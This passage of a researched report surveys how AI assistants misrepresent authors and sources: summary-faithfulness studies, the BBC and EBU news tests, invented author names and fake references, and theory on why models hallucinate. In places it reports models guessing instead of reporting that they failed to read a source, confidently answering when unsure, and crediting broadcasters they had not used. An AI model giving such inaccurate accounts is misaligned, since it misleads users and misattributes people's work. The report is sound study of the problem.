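These figures look far better than the writers' marks, but they are shares of claims, not of summaries. Claude 3 Opus made about 23 claims per summary, so a rate of 91% leaves around two that the reader did not fully accept. The older version of GPT-4 would leave five or six. An author using the four-point scale might well have withheld the top mark from such summaries, so the two studies' results may be closer than they look. But many of the doubtful claims were partly right. The readers rejected only 2% of Claude 3 Opus's claims outright, and 11% of Mixtral's.

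The errors were much like those in the short stories. Most concerned events or the state of a character or relationship, and a reader had to reason from indirect evidence to refute about half of them. According to one summary, a character's father presses him to join the family business, but in the book the father bribes people to get him his dream job.

Each reader spent about 11 hours on the five summaries of a book. That time isn't directly comparable to the writers' ten minutes, because the readers had to judge about 120 claims and look for evidence. One reader could tell "right away" whether a claim about a theme was true, but then struggled to find a quotation that proved it. So a reader who remembers a book well may be nearly as quick as its author at spotting a false statement about the plot. But she can't say whether a summary conveys what the author hoped to express, which *Reading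 Subtext* required for its top mark for analysis.

Automatic grading was also unreliable. The best method gave Claude 3 Opus the whole book and asked it to check one claim at a time. It scored 58 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of unfaithful claims it caught with the share of claims it flagged that were in fact unfaithful. Subbiah and colleagues later tried the *FABLES* grader on their short-story summaries, and it gave all three models an average of 0.99 out of 1, even though the writers had found Llama's summaries much worse than the others.

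### The BBC's test of four assistants

News organisations are in a similar position to authors when a chatbot uses their reporting to answer questions. In December 2024 the BBC put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. It asked the assistants to use BBC News sources where possible and lifted the blocks that normally keep them off its website. Forty-five BBC journalists then graded 362 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one.

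For *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (February 2025), the BBC had journalists grade AI answers to questions in their areas of expertise, and "in many cases" the journalist had written an article that the answer cited. The report does not give the number of such cases or indicate whether these journalists graded differently from their colleagues.

The journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers and at least minor ones in 91%. These figures count every kind of fault, such as missing context, and include answers that used nothing from the BBC. An author would probably care more about how well each answer represented the BBC content it did use, which the journalists also rated. They found significant problems of this kind in 34% of Gemini's answers, 27% of Copilot's, 17% of Perplexity's and 15% of ChatGPT's. The published counts add up to 52 of 240 answers,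 or 22%. About a third of the 240 had no problems at all in how they represented BBC content.

Two of the BBC's other figures may be too high. It reported that 13% of the quotations from its articles were altered or did not appear in the article cited, but it calculated this by dividing eight faulty quotations by the 62 answers that contained BBC quotations. An answer can contain several quotations, so the share that were wrong was probably lower. The BBC also reported that 19% of answers citing its content introduced factual errors, a figure it seems to have reached by dividing 45 errors by about 240 answers. If some answers had more than one error, fewer than 19% were affected.

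The examples range from small to serious. Perplexity changed "funny" to "loving" in a statement by the family of the singer Liam Payne, who had just died. It also presented harsh criticism of the early response to Covid-19 in Wales, made by a lawyer for bereaved families, as the official inquiry's conclusion. In an answer that drew mainly on an analysis by the BBC journalist Jeremy Bowen, Perplexity wrote that Iran had shown "restraint" and called Israel's actions "aggressive". Bowen's article did not use those phrases, but a reader who followed the citation might have attributed them to him.

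Other errors did not misrepresent the article. When asked for the latest on Scottish independence, Copilot relied on a BBC page from 2022 and described a campaign by Nicola Sturgeon, who had since left office, as recent. The journalists were right to fault this as an answer about the news, but it was faithful to the outdated page.

### Twenty-two broadcasters repeat the test

The BBC then worked with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, on a larger study. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. In May and June 2025, each broadcaster asked the free versions of the same four assistants 30 shared questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and instructed them to use its own reporting where possible. The broadcasters had 271 journalists grade 2,709 answers to these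 questions and 353 answers to local questions that some broadcasters had added.

Forty-five percent of the answers to the shared questions had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by problems with accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The table shows the share of each assistant's answers with a significant problem, based on the EBU's published counts. The quotations column includes only answers that contained a direct quotation.

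| Assistant | Any problem | Sourcing | Facts | Quotations | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the worst total, mostly because of sourcing problems, but it had the fewest answers with significant factual errors. Press coverage of such studies tends to lead with totals, which don't show this difference. Copilot's answers were short, which probably explains why it rarely misquoted anyone and left out so much context.

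The 31% sourcing figure is also hard to interpret because it combines answers that cite an article for a claim the article does not contain with answers that provide no link. A missing link denies an author credit for her work but doesn't credit her with something she didn't write, so the figure can't serve as a rate of false attribution.

A better figure for that purpose appears later in the report. About four in five answers referred to content from the broadcaster whose journalists were grading them. In 15% of these, the journalists found that the assistant had significantly misrepresented that content, through factual errors or faulty quotations. Some cases closely resemble the errors in the historian's table:

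- ChatGPT told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary. The SRF article it cited made the opposite point, that the EU was reluctant to criticise Hungary.
- ChatGPT claimed that an article by Janne Toivonen, who covers the EU for the Finnish broadcaster Yle, discussed how Viktor Orbán had weakened the independence of Hungary's judges. The article did not mention this.
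- Gemini attributed to the Belgian broadcaster VRT the view that there would have been no AI revolution without Nvidia. VRT had been quoting an economist.

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of errors that accompanied the study, describes another case. Perplexity found nothing on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. It concluded that, according to the website, he had not, which attributed to GPB a denial it had never published.

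Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had a problem with them. This figure is easier to interpret than the BBC's earlier one because it divides one count of answers by another. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted the union leader Sharon Graham on "drastic pay reductions". Her actual words were "savage pay cuts", so Perplexity had put a paraphrase in quotation marks, much as Ars Technica did with Shambaugh. The same answer quoted a spokesperson for the city council, but the BBC's journalists could not find that statement in the cited article or anywhere else, and it was probably invented.

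The journalists graded how an assistant had treated their employer's reporting. The EBU does not record how often they had written the article in question, so it would be a stretch to call them its authors. Many answers also drew on several outlets. The journalists' feedback suggests that checking one answer properly could take multiple hours, whereas the short-story writers could grade three summaries in minutes because they already knew their own stories. Even a journalist who had covered the tariffs had to open each link and look for the claim.

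The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. For quotations, the range was 2% to 25%. The assistants may do worse in some languages or with some websites, but the journalists may also have differed in strictness. One at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected that ChatGPT had described the politician Jordan Bardella as lacking "experience" when the source suggested that he lacked "preparation". Another journalist might not have objected. The EBU gave all the journalists the same guidance and examples, but it acknowledges that they probably still interpreted the criteria differently.

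Only the BBC's results can be compared across the two rounds. The share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. Gemini and Copilot became more accurate, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not. The comparison is rough because the rounds differed in two ways. The second round used free versions of the assistants, while the first had used paid versions of some, a change that should have made improvement harder to see. But the organisers also had to choose the second round's questions further ahead, so fewer of them concerned fast-moving stories, on which assistants do badly.

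The results are now dated because they describe products from the middle of 2025, with the free version of ChatGPT running on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still cited the 45% figure from the previous October.

### What the judges had at stake

Broadcasters have an interest in these results because a high error rate helps their case against AI companies. In the foreword to the larger study, senior figures at the BBC and the EBU complain that these companies use news without permission and may divert readers from publishers' websites, and they ask regulators to act. The organisers hid the names of the assistants so that journalists could not favour one over another, but the journalists knew that an AI system had written the answers.

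In the EBU study, staff at each broadcaster checked that there was clear evidence for every significant problem, and a central team then reviewed the data. These checks should have removed many exaggerated complaints, although most of the checkers worked for the same organisations as the journalists. The checks would have been less useful for finding errors that the first journalist had missed. In its own earlier study, the BBC ran a small test of whether different journalists gave the same marks and found moderate agreement.

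A more serious gap is that none of these studies mixed human-written summaries or answers in with the AI-generated ones. An editor's summary of a short story would presumably also fall short of the author's top mark sometimes, and reporters misquote people. The EBU concedes that all media organisations occasionally make such errors, but points out that they have procedures for correcting them. That is a fair argument about accountability, but it doesn't settle whether a chatbot is more likely than a hurried human to misrepresent an author. Researchers could find out by having authors grade both kinds of account without knowing which was which.

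The broadcasters' tests also differed from ordinary use in ways that could have raised or lowered the error rate. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI assistants from their websites and lifted the blocks only for the study. Ordinarily, an assistant might be unable to open the article, and in the experiments by Guo and colleagues, models often guessed in such cases instead of reporting the failure. But the request to use a particular broadcaster's reporting may have encouraged assistants to name that broadcaster whether or not they had used it. In 15% of answers, most of them from Gemini, the assistant credited the broadcaster with information but gave no link to support the claim.

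## How often models credit people with work they did not produce

The short-story writers and the broadcasters graded models that could read the text or search for it. Other researchers have tested what models do from memory by asking them who wrote particular papers, since anyone can check the answer in a database. When the paper is obscure, models get nearly all the names wrong. Researchers have also searched published papers for references to works that do not exist, which usually make up less than 1% of all references.

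### Naming the authors of 9,108 papers

In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the title and year of a paper and asked who wrote it. The models could not search and were told to return only a list of names.

The researchers expected models to do better on papers that appear often in their training data. The companies keep that data secret, so the researchers used each paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often it appears. Highly cited papers appear more often in two large, publicly searchable collections of training text. From 1.92 million papers in English, all published by 2019, the researchers drew 9,108 in eight scientific fields and sorted them into 13 bands, from 0–2 citations to more than 4,096. They wanted 100 papers per field in each band, but only 178 papers in the whole collection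 reached the top band.

To score an answer, they compared the model's list of names with the true one:

error = (H + U) / (M + H + U)

Here M is the number of true authors the model named, H the number of wrong names it gave, and U the number of true authors it left out. Suppose A, B and C wrote a paper and the model answers "A, D". A is correct, so M = 1. D is wrong, so H = 1. B and C are missing, so U = 2. The error is 3/4. It would be 0 for a perfect answer and 1 for an answer with no correct names.

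For papers with 0–2 citations, the average error was above 98% for all three models. It fell steadily as citations rose, and in the most-cited band it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each doubling of a paper's citations cut the odds of an error by about a third. Rewording the request to stress care and accuracy made almost no difference to DeepSeek-R1's results.

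The models' averages over the whole sample, 85% to 91%, make them look more accurate than they would be on the scientific literature as a whole, because famous papers make up a far larger share of the sample. Half the papers in the full collection had seven citations or fewer. For papers with five to eight citations, more than 97% of the names the models gave were wrong. The test left out history, but history papers in the collection averaged fewer than six citations, against 45 in biology, so the models would probably have done badly on an article like "The Empty Ledger".

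Models did especially badly on papers with a single author. They gave 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were wrong, and usually left out the real author. On longer author lists, models did best with the first author. But even when GPT-4o got at least one name right, it missed the first author in 42% of cases and the tenth in 71%.

### Whether the model knows and cannot say

A wrong answer might mean that the model never learned who wrote the paper, or that it learned this but failed to recall it. To distinguish between the two, Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-4o a multiple-choice test on the same papers. Each question offered four complete author lists, and the three wrong ones contained names drawn at random from the same field. They corrected the scores for guessing, so 0 means chance performance and 1 means every answer was right.

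GPT-4o scored 0.79 on the least cited papers, although it could name almost none of their authors unaided. The researchers conclude that the model has often stored the fact and that most of its failures come from not recalling it.

That conclusion needs some caution because GPT-4o could have picked the right list without knowing anything about the paper. Real co-authors tend to have written other papers together, unlike names drawn at random. The researchers ran a harder version in which each wrong list kept the true first author and replaced one other name with a real collaborator of that author. For papers with one author, the wrong options were three of that author's collaborators. The score for the least cited papers dropped to 0.53.

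| Times cited | Share of the full collection | GPT-4o's error when naming authors | Multiple choice, random names | Multiple choice, real collaborators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 36.9% | 99% | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 17–32 | 12.9% | 97% | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 129–256 | 2.9% | 93% | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 1,025–2,048 | 0.1% | 73% | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| More than 4,096 | under 0.1% | 36% | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Even 0.53 may be too high. Each wrong list differs from the true one by a single name, so for papers with several authors the true list is often the one most similar to the other three, and a model could choose it for that reason. GPT-4o probably stores something about many obscure papers, but it is hard to say how much of that is knowledge of who wrote them.

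The researchers also examined the internal activity of two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, because outsiders cannot inspect that of GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5. They recorded each model's activity just before it generated the first name and used it to predict how often the paper in question had been cited. The prediction accounted for about 60% of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 13% for a prediction from the words of the title. So each model's internal state already reflected how well known the paper was before the model named anyone. Answers were better for papers with higher predicted citations, though still poor. Qwen's average error was 99% for the tenth of papers with the lowest predicted citations and 84% for the tenth with the highest.

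To test whether this state affects the answer, the researchers took 50 papers per model that the model normally handled well and pushed its activity away from the pattern associated with correct answers. Errors rose from 10% to 70% in Qwen and from 36% to 82% in Mistral. Pushing in random directions also raised errors, to as much as 48% in Qwen and 52% in Mistral, so part of the effect came from disturbing the model in any direction. Pushing toward the pattern did not help either model name authors it had missed.

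The models had no way to answer "I don't know", so the 98% figure doesn't predict how a chatbot would behave in ordinary use. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the rates may overstate how often an assistant that can decline would volunteer false names. A chatbot with web access could also look up the paper. The test's firmest result is the difference between famous and obscure papers, which held in all eight fields and for all three models.

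### Benchmarks on facts about people

OpenAI has tested its models on PersonQA, a set of questions about people that can be answered from public information. Blockchain.News' *PersonQA Benchmark Reveals Increasing Hallucination Rates in OpenAI Models* (2026) lists hallucination rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. It suggests that newer models may be making the problem worse, but release date alone does not explain the differences. GPT-4.5, which came out shortly before o3 and o4-mini, had a rate of 19%, according to a table that Puneet Anand compiled for the monitoring company AIMon. And o4-mini is a small model, so one would expect it to store fewer facts.

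A hallucination rate is hard to interpret by itself because a model could lower it either by knowing more or by declining to answer more often. In the same table, GPT-4.5 answered 78% of the questions correctly and o4-mini 36%. If these percentages and the hallucination rates are all shares of the whole test, GPT-4.5 left about 3% of the questions unanswered and o4-mini about 16%. An author who asked a model about herself would notice whether it answered correctly or declined.

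A related benchmark, FActScore, tests models by checking each claim in short biographies they write. In results OpenAI published in 2025, seven models had error rates from 3.7% to 37.7% without web search. OpenAI gave rates with search for five of the seven, and these ranged from 1.0% to 5.7%. Search clearly helps, though some of the drop in the highest rate may be due to the two missing models. The benchmark's subjects also come from Wikipedia, so they are easier to look up than most authors.

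The documentation for this year's models has less information about how they answer questions about people. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions without search less often than Mythos 5 did. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score (right minus wrong) was slightly lower. In July Anthropic had described "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a hallucination test, but two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that the card contains "barely any details" about it, not even the number of questions. Current models may well do much better than o4-mini on questions about people, but these results can't confirm it.

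### Invented references among 111 million

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for the errors that had reached the literature. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dated January 2020 to August 2025, from four large collections.

The researchers' software looked up the title of each reference in two scholarly databases and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed items that were not academic works, such as news stories, and corrected titles that the software had misread. That left 1.54% without a match. The researchers searched for these on Google Scholar and counted the ones they could not find as unmatched.

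An unmatched reference may be a real report that no database lists, or a real title that the software mangled. The researchers measured the unmatched share before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when it was fairly stable, and treated only the later excess as invented. This method estimates the overall share of invented references but can't identify which ones are invented. If 1% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4% had none in 2025, for example, it would put the invented share at 0.4%.

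The excess grew from 2023, most steeply after the middle of 2024. The table gives the estimates for August 2025.

| Collection | Contents | Invented share of references | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
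| PubMed Central | Biomedical journal articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The researchers estimate 146,932 invented references in these four collections for the whole of 2025. The figure is less exact than it looks, because they assumed that the trend continued from August to December and based the PubMed Central part on a 10% sample.

The estimate may also be too low. A made-up title counts as genuine if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so the nonexistent article credited to Ben Williamson, which had 43 citations, would probably have passed. A real title with the wrong authors also passes, because the software checks only titles. But anything besides AI that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate the estimate. The link with AI is still fairly convincing. Across arXiv subfields, the share of invented references was higher where more abstracts showed signs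 of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern held across individual papers.

Most of the increase came from papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match. Papers with mostly fake references remained rare. This suggests that many authors accept a few bad suggestions among good ones. A reader who checks three or four references in such a paper would probably find nothing wrong.

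### Who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues also examined the author names in invented references on arXiv. These names were 22% less likely than those in genuine references to match any known researcher, so models often make up the author along with the title. When a name did match someone, that person had on average published 69% more papers and received 58% more citations than researchers named in comparable genuine references. The share of men's names was also 6.4 percentage points higher.

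Naddaf and Quill analyze a fabricated reference that GPT-4o produced in an experiment. It attributes a nonexistent 2022 article on single-session interventions for mental health, supposedly in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, to Schleider, Abel and Weisz. Schleider has published on that subject, the other two have written papers with Schleider, and the volume and page numbers are plausible. In an interview for CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University also described real authors being credited with invented research. He began studying the problem after an AI app inserted a fake reference into one of his own papers, which several reviewers missed before an editor caught it.

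Together with the results of *Dreaming Up Authors*, this means that a little-known scholar is likely to see her paper credited to someone else, while a well-known scholar is more likely to be credited with papers she didn't write.

The bias towards prominent authors seems to extend to real references. In papers that contained invented references, the genuine ones also favoured prominent authors more than references did in papers of the same date, subfield and reference-list length. An author may lose credit because a model suggests better-known colleagues, even if its output contains nothing false about her.

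### Why other counts differ

Topaz and his colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 that were probably invented, in 2,810 papers. That is about one reference in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 works out to one in 370.

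The *Lancet* figure includes 2023, when invented references were rare, but the difference in dates explains only part of the gap, a factor of roughly three. The choice of references probably matters more. HealthDay (2026) reports that the team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, the number that the US medical database assigns to each article it lists, and left out the other 23%. An article that doesn't exist has no such number unless somebody attaches a wrong one, so most of the fakes were probably among the references left out. The team found that 91% of its flags were correct but, as Practical Neurology notes, did not estimate how many fakes it had missed. It also could not determine what caused the fakes, some of which may come from businesses that sell fraudulent papers.

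For these reasons, the audit is better evidence of the trend than of the total. About one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. In one article on a surgical technique, 18 of the 30 references were fake, all credited to real urologists. The University of Eastern Finland (2026), whose researchers took part in the audit, reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

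More audits have covered computing conferences than any other part of the literature, and their results depend heavily on what they count. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) examined accepted papers from four leading conferences. It counted only works that do not exist and references whose author lists are substantially wrong, ignoring wrong years and small differences in names. The second category is unusual in these audits and matters to authors because it includes real papers credited to the wrong people. The table also includes *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), which covers nearly 18,000 papers on language technology, and *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026), which compares four computing conferences in 2021 and 2025.

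| Audit | Papers covered | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | About 5% had two or more |
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | NeurIPS, 2025 | About 1% had one or more |
| *HalluCitation Matters* | Three conferences on language technology | About 0.3% in 2024, 2.6% in 2025 |
| *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* | Four computing conferences, 2025 | 2–6% had one or more |
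| *Testing Our Foundations* | SIGCSE TS, a computing education conference, 2026 | 2.3% had one or more |

The first two audits covered the same NeurIPS papers, but their counts differ by a factor of five or more. The lower count comes from GPTZero, which sells detection software. Its staff confirmed each fake by hand and did not try to find every wrong author list.

Automatic checks without that kind of confirmation can badly overstate the problem. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026) ran one on 5,514 references in survey papers about AI, and 939, or 17%, seemed not to exist. In more than three-quarters of these cases the software had misread the text, and in another 16% a link was broken. Only about 48 references, less than 1% of the total, were untraceable. *Testing Our Foundations* started with 464 suspicious references and found that 30 were invented.

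Naddaf and Quill made a rougher estimate that extends beyond computing and medicine. Working with the screening company Grounded AI, they took about 4,000 publications of all kinds from 2025, ranked them by how suspicious their references looked, and checked the top 100 by hand. Sixty-five had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. If the rate of 65 in 4,000 held across the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would be affected. The real number is probably higher, because nobody checked the publications below the top 100 by hand.

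### From the laboratory to the printed page

*GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that they invented between 14% and 95% of the references they were asked for. It also checked 56,381 papers published at leading conferences from 2020 to 2025, but only 1.07% contained at least one invalid reference.

Much of this gap arises because an experiment counts only references that a model supplied, whereas a published paper also contains references its authors found themselves. If authors took 2% of their references from a model without checking, and the model had invented a fifth of those, 0.4% of all their references would be fake, which is close to the figure for arXiv. The works that people cite are also, by definition, cited more often than a random sample of the literature, and models do better on frequently cited works.

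Authors also remove some fake references before they submit, so Zhao and colleagues regard laboratory rates as an upper limit. But 41.5% of researchers surveyed for *GhostCite* said they paste in references without checking them. The people who most need to check may also be the least able to recognise a fake. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers had invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors.

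Evidence is mixed on whether journals catch fake references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into print and found that 85% of the fakes remained in the published versions. But Joe Shockman, the chief executive of Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that his company's software flags about ten times as many problem references in submitted manuscripts as in published work. He sells the software, so he has an interest in reporting a large difference. Still, the two findings could both be right, because the preprint study followed only manuscripts that a journal went on to publish. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, rejected a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references, and the study would not have included papers like those. Editors may be catching fakes mostly by rejecting whole manuscripts,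 while doing little to correct the reference lists of the papers they accept.

None of these filters applies when an author asks a chatbot about her own work, so her risk is closer to the laboratory rates than to the published ones if the chatbot answers from memory and doesn't decline. Her risk is probably much lower if the chatbot searches first, but the studies of author names and published references don't measure this.

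### The human baseline

People also get references wrong. Systematic reviews have found errors in about one in four references in medical journals, according to CIDRAP's report on the *Lancet* audit. The usual errors are a misspelled name or a wrong year, journal or identifier, and readers can often still find the work. In the experiment that produced the fake article credited to Schleider, GPT-4o wrote six reviews of mental health research with 176 references in total. It invented nearly 20% of them, and 45% of the rest contained errors. Even when the cited work was real, GPT-4o seems to have made errors more often than human authors do, although the fields and the definitions of an error differ.

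Human errors spread as well. *GhostCite* describes a machine-learning paper, AugMix, whose title appears incorrectly in 16 conference papers. Google Scholar lists 220 citations for the wrong title. These references are to a real paper, but an automatic check could easily count them as invented. In another case, the researchers traced an error from one leading paper to later papers that had copied the reference.

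None of this covers misquotation, which is citing a real paper for a claim it does not contain. That is closer to what the chatbot did to the historian. Naddaf and Quill, citing 2025 work by Baethge and Jergas, list misquotation among the problems journals had before generative AI. A count of misquoted papers from this year would therefore need an equivalent count from before late 2022, as the unmatched titles did, to avoid blaming AI for human carelessness that predates it.

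Zhao and colleagues believe that misdescribed real papers are more common than invented ones, but they did not measure the misdescribed ones. The closest figure is for news, where journalists in the EBU study found that assistants had significantly misrepresented a broadcaster's content in 15% of the answers that used it. Cost is a large part of why misdescription is hard to measure in scholarly work. Russinovich and colleagues could spend about four cents to check whether all the references in a paper exist. To check what the paper says about those works, someone has to find each one, read it and compare it with the sentence that cites it.

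## Why models invent claims about people they partly know

Zhong and colleagues found that three leading models could almost never name who wrote little-cited papers. Missing knowledge explains why a chatbot's answer is wrong, but not why it answers when it could say "I don't know". Statistical theory and research on models' internal activity explain different parts of this behavior. Much less is known about whether it matters that the author is asking.

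### A birthday and a dissertation

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with questions about its own first author, Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of his doctoral dissertation.

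| | Title | University and year |
|---|---|---|
| Actual dissertation | *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning* | Carnegie Mellon, 2001 |
| ChatGPT | "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" | Carnegie Mellon, 2002 |
| DeepSeek | "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" | Harvard, 2005 |
| Llama | "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" | MIT, 2007 |

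All three invented titles would suit a computer scientist who studies how machines learn. ChatGPT also got the university right and was only one year off on the date. The models had evidently learned enough about Kalai to place him in his field, but not enough to produce the correct title. This partial knowledge makes the errors harder to catch, because a colleague who knew Kalai's work only in general terms could easily believe any of the answers.

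### Recognising true statements and generating them

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, they fit a model to an enormous body of text, which produces a base model that can continue any passage. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Kalai and colleagues explain how pretraining produces errors and why post-training fails to remove them.

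Their argument about pretraining compares generating statements with a simpler task. Imagine a list of statements about birthdays. Half come from the training text, which for simplicity contains no errors, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The task is to mark each statement as valid or invalid. Any language model can be used for this, because it assigns a probability to every statement. One simply marks a statement as valid if its probability is above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

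error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of the list that the model marks wrongly. V is the number of valid responses and E is the number of plausible errors, so V/E is small when plausible errors far outnumber valid responses. A question about someone's birthday has two valid responses, the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so V/E is about half a percent.

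The last term, δ (delta), measures one kind of poor calibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the two rates differed much, the model could fit the text better just by scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down.

The proof treats the two kinds of marking error separately. If the model marks a falsehood as valid, it has given it a high probability and will sometimes generate it. If the model marks a true statement as invalid, it has given it a low probability. But a calibrated model has to generate low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the training text. Few of the possible low-probability statements are true, so most of the ones it generates are false. The factor of 2 arises because true statements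 make up only half the list, so a model that misses a tenth of them gets a twentieth of the list wrong.

A base model can generate falsehoods even if it never saw one in training. It makes few spelling mistakes because spelling has patterns it can learn, but it can't work out a person's birth date from their name or career.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often a base model will be wrong about facts that follow no pattern. The estimate depends on the singleton rate, the share of facts of a given kind that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

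The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 moths, and 20 of them belong to species she has caught only once. The chance that her next moth belongs to a species she hasn't caught before is then about 20%. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in the training data, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model can only guess at those. The theorem therefore doesn't mean that a model gets the facts that appear once wrong.

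The full result subtracts three corrections from the singleton rate:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and N is the number of training examples. The term with N allows for chance in which facts the training data includes, and the result holds with a probability of at least 99%. The corrections other than δ reduce the 20% to about 18% with 100 million examples about birthdays, and to less than 8% with one million. The often-quoted 20% is therefore a good approximation only for very large collections of facts and a well-calibrated model.

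The theory predicts errors about works like the historian's article. Library catalogues and a few bibliographies may have put the title "The Empty Ledger" into the training data several times. Her argument about missing payments might appear there only in the article itself, if at all, because papers that cite an article in a footnote rarely explain its argument. If the same is true of most little-cited articles, a base model should often be wrong about what they argue. However, the theorem applies to the whole class and can't predict what a model will get wrong about her article.

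An article's argument also differs from a birthday because the title gives clues to it, whereas the theorem assumes that each possible answer is equally likely to be correct. Those clues help the model guess the subject and make its wrong guesses more believable. A summary makes many claims, and Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains even one falsehood, so by their measure a long summary has more chances to fail than a date.

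### Tests and extensions of the theory

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested an earlier version of the singleton result by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They trained simple language models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it, on 10,000 film records that listed an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of training records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

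The error rate was only about half the singleton rate, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the models' calibration also got worse as singletons became more common. Miao and Kearns then deliberately made calibration worse by repeating as little as 5% of the training data. This could reduce false statements by up to 40%, both in the simple models and in language models trained on made-up biographies. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight setups. These results support the theory's claim that a model can trade calibration for fewer errors, although the experiments were far smaller and tidier than the training of a commercial chatbot.

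Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They concluded that hallucination depends on whether the model generates statements that were not in its training data, which they call innovation. A model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone cannot eliminate the errors. Under their definitions, a model that never innovates cannot hallucinate.

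Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is too pessimistic for a good model. Under that assumption, a sound inference about the historian's article is no more likely to be true than a wild guess. But an author who asks what a chatbot thinks of her article usually wants something new, so a model that only repeated its training data wouldn't help her much.

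### Why models still guess after post-training

A finished chatbot does not have to invent things. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that would never hallucinate because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does simple arithmetic, and otherwise replies "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of their paper, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since models can decline to answer.

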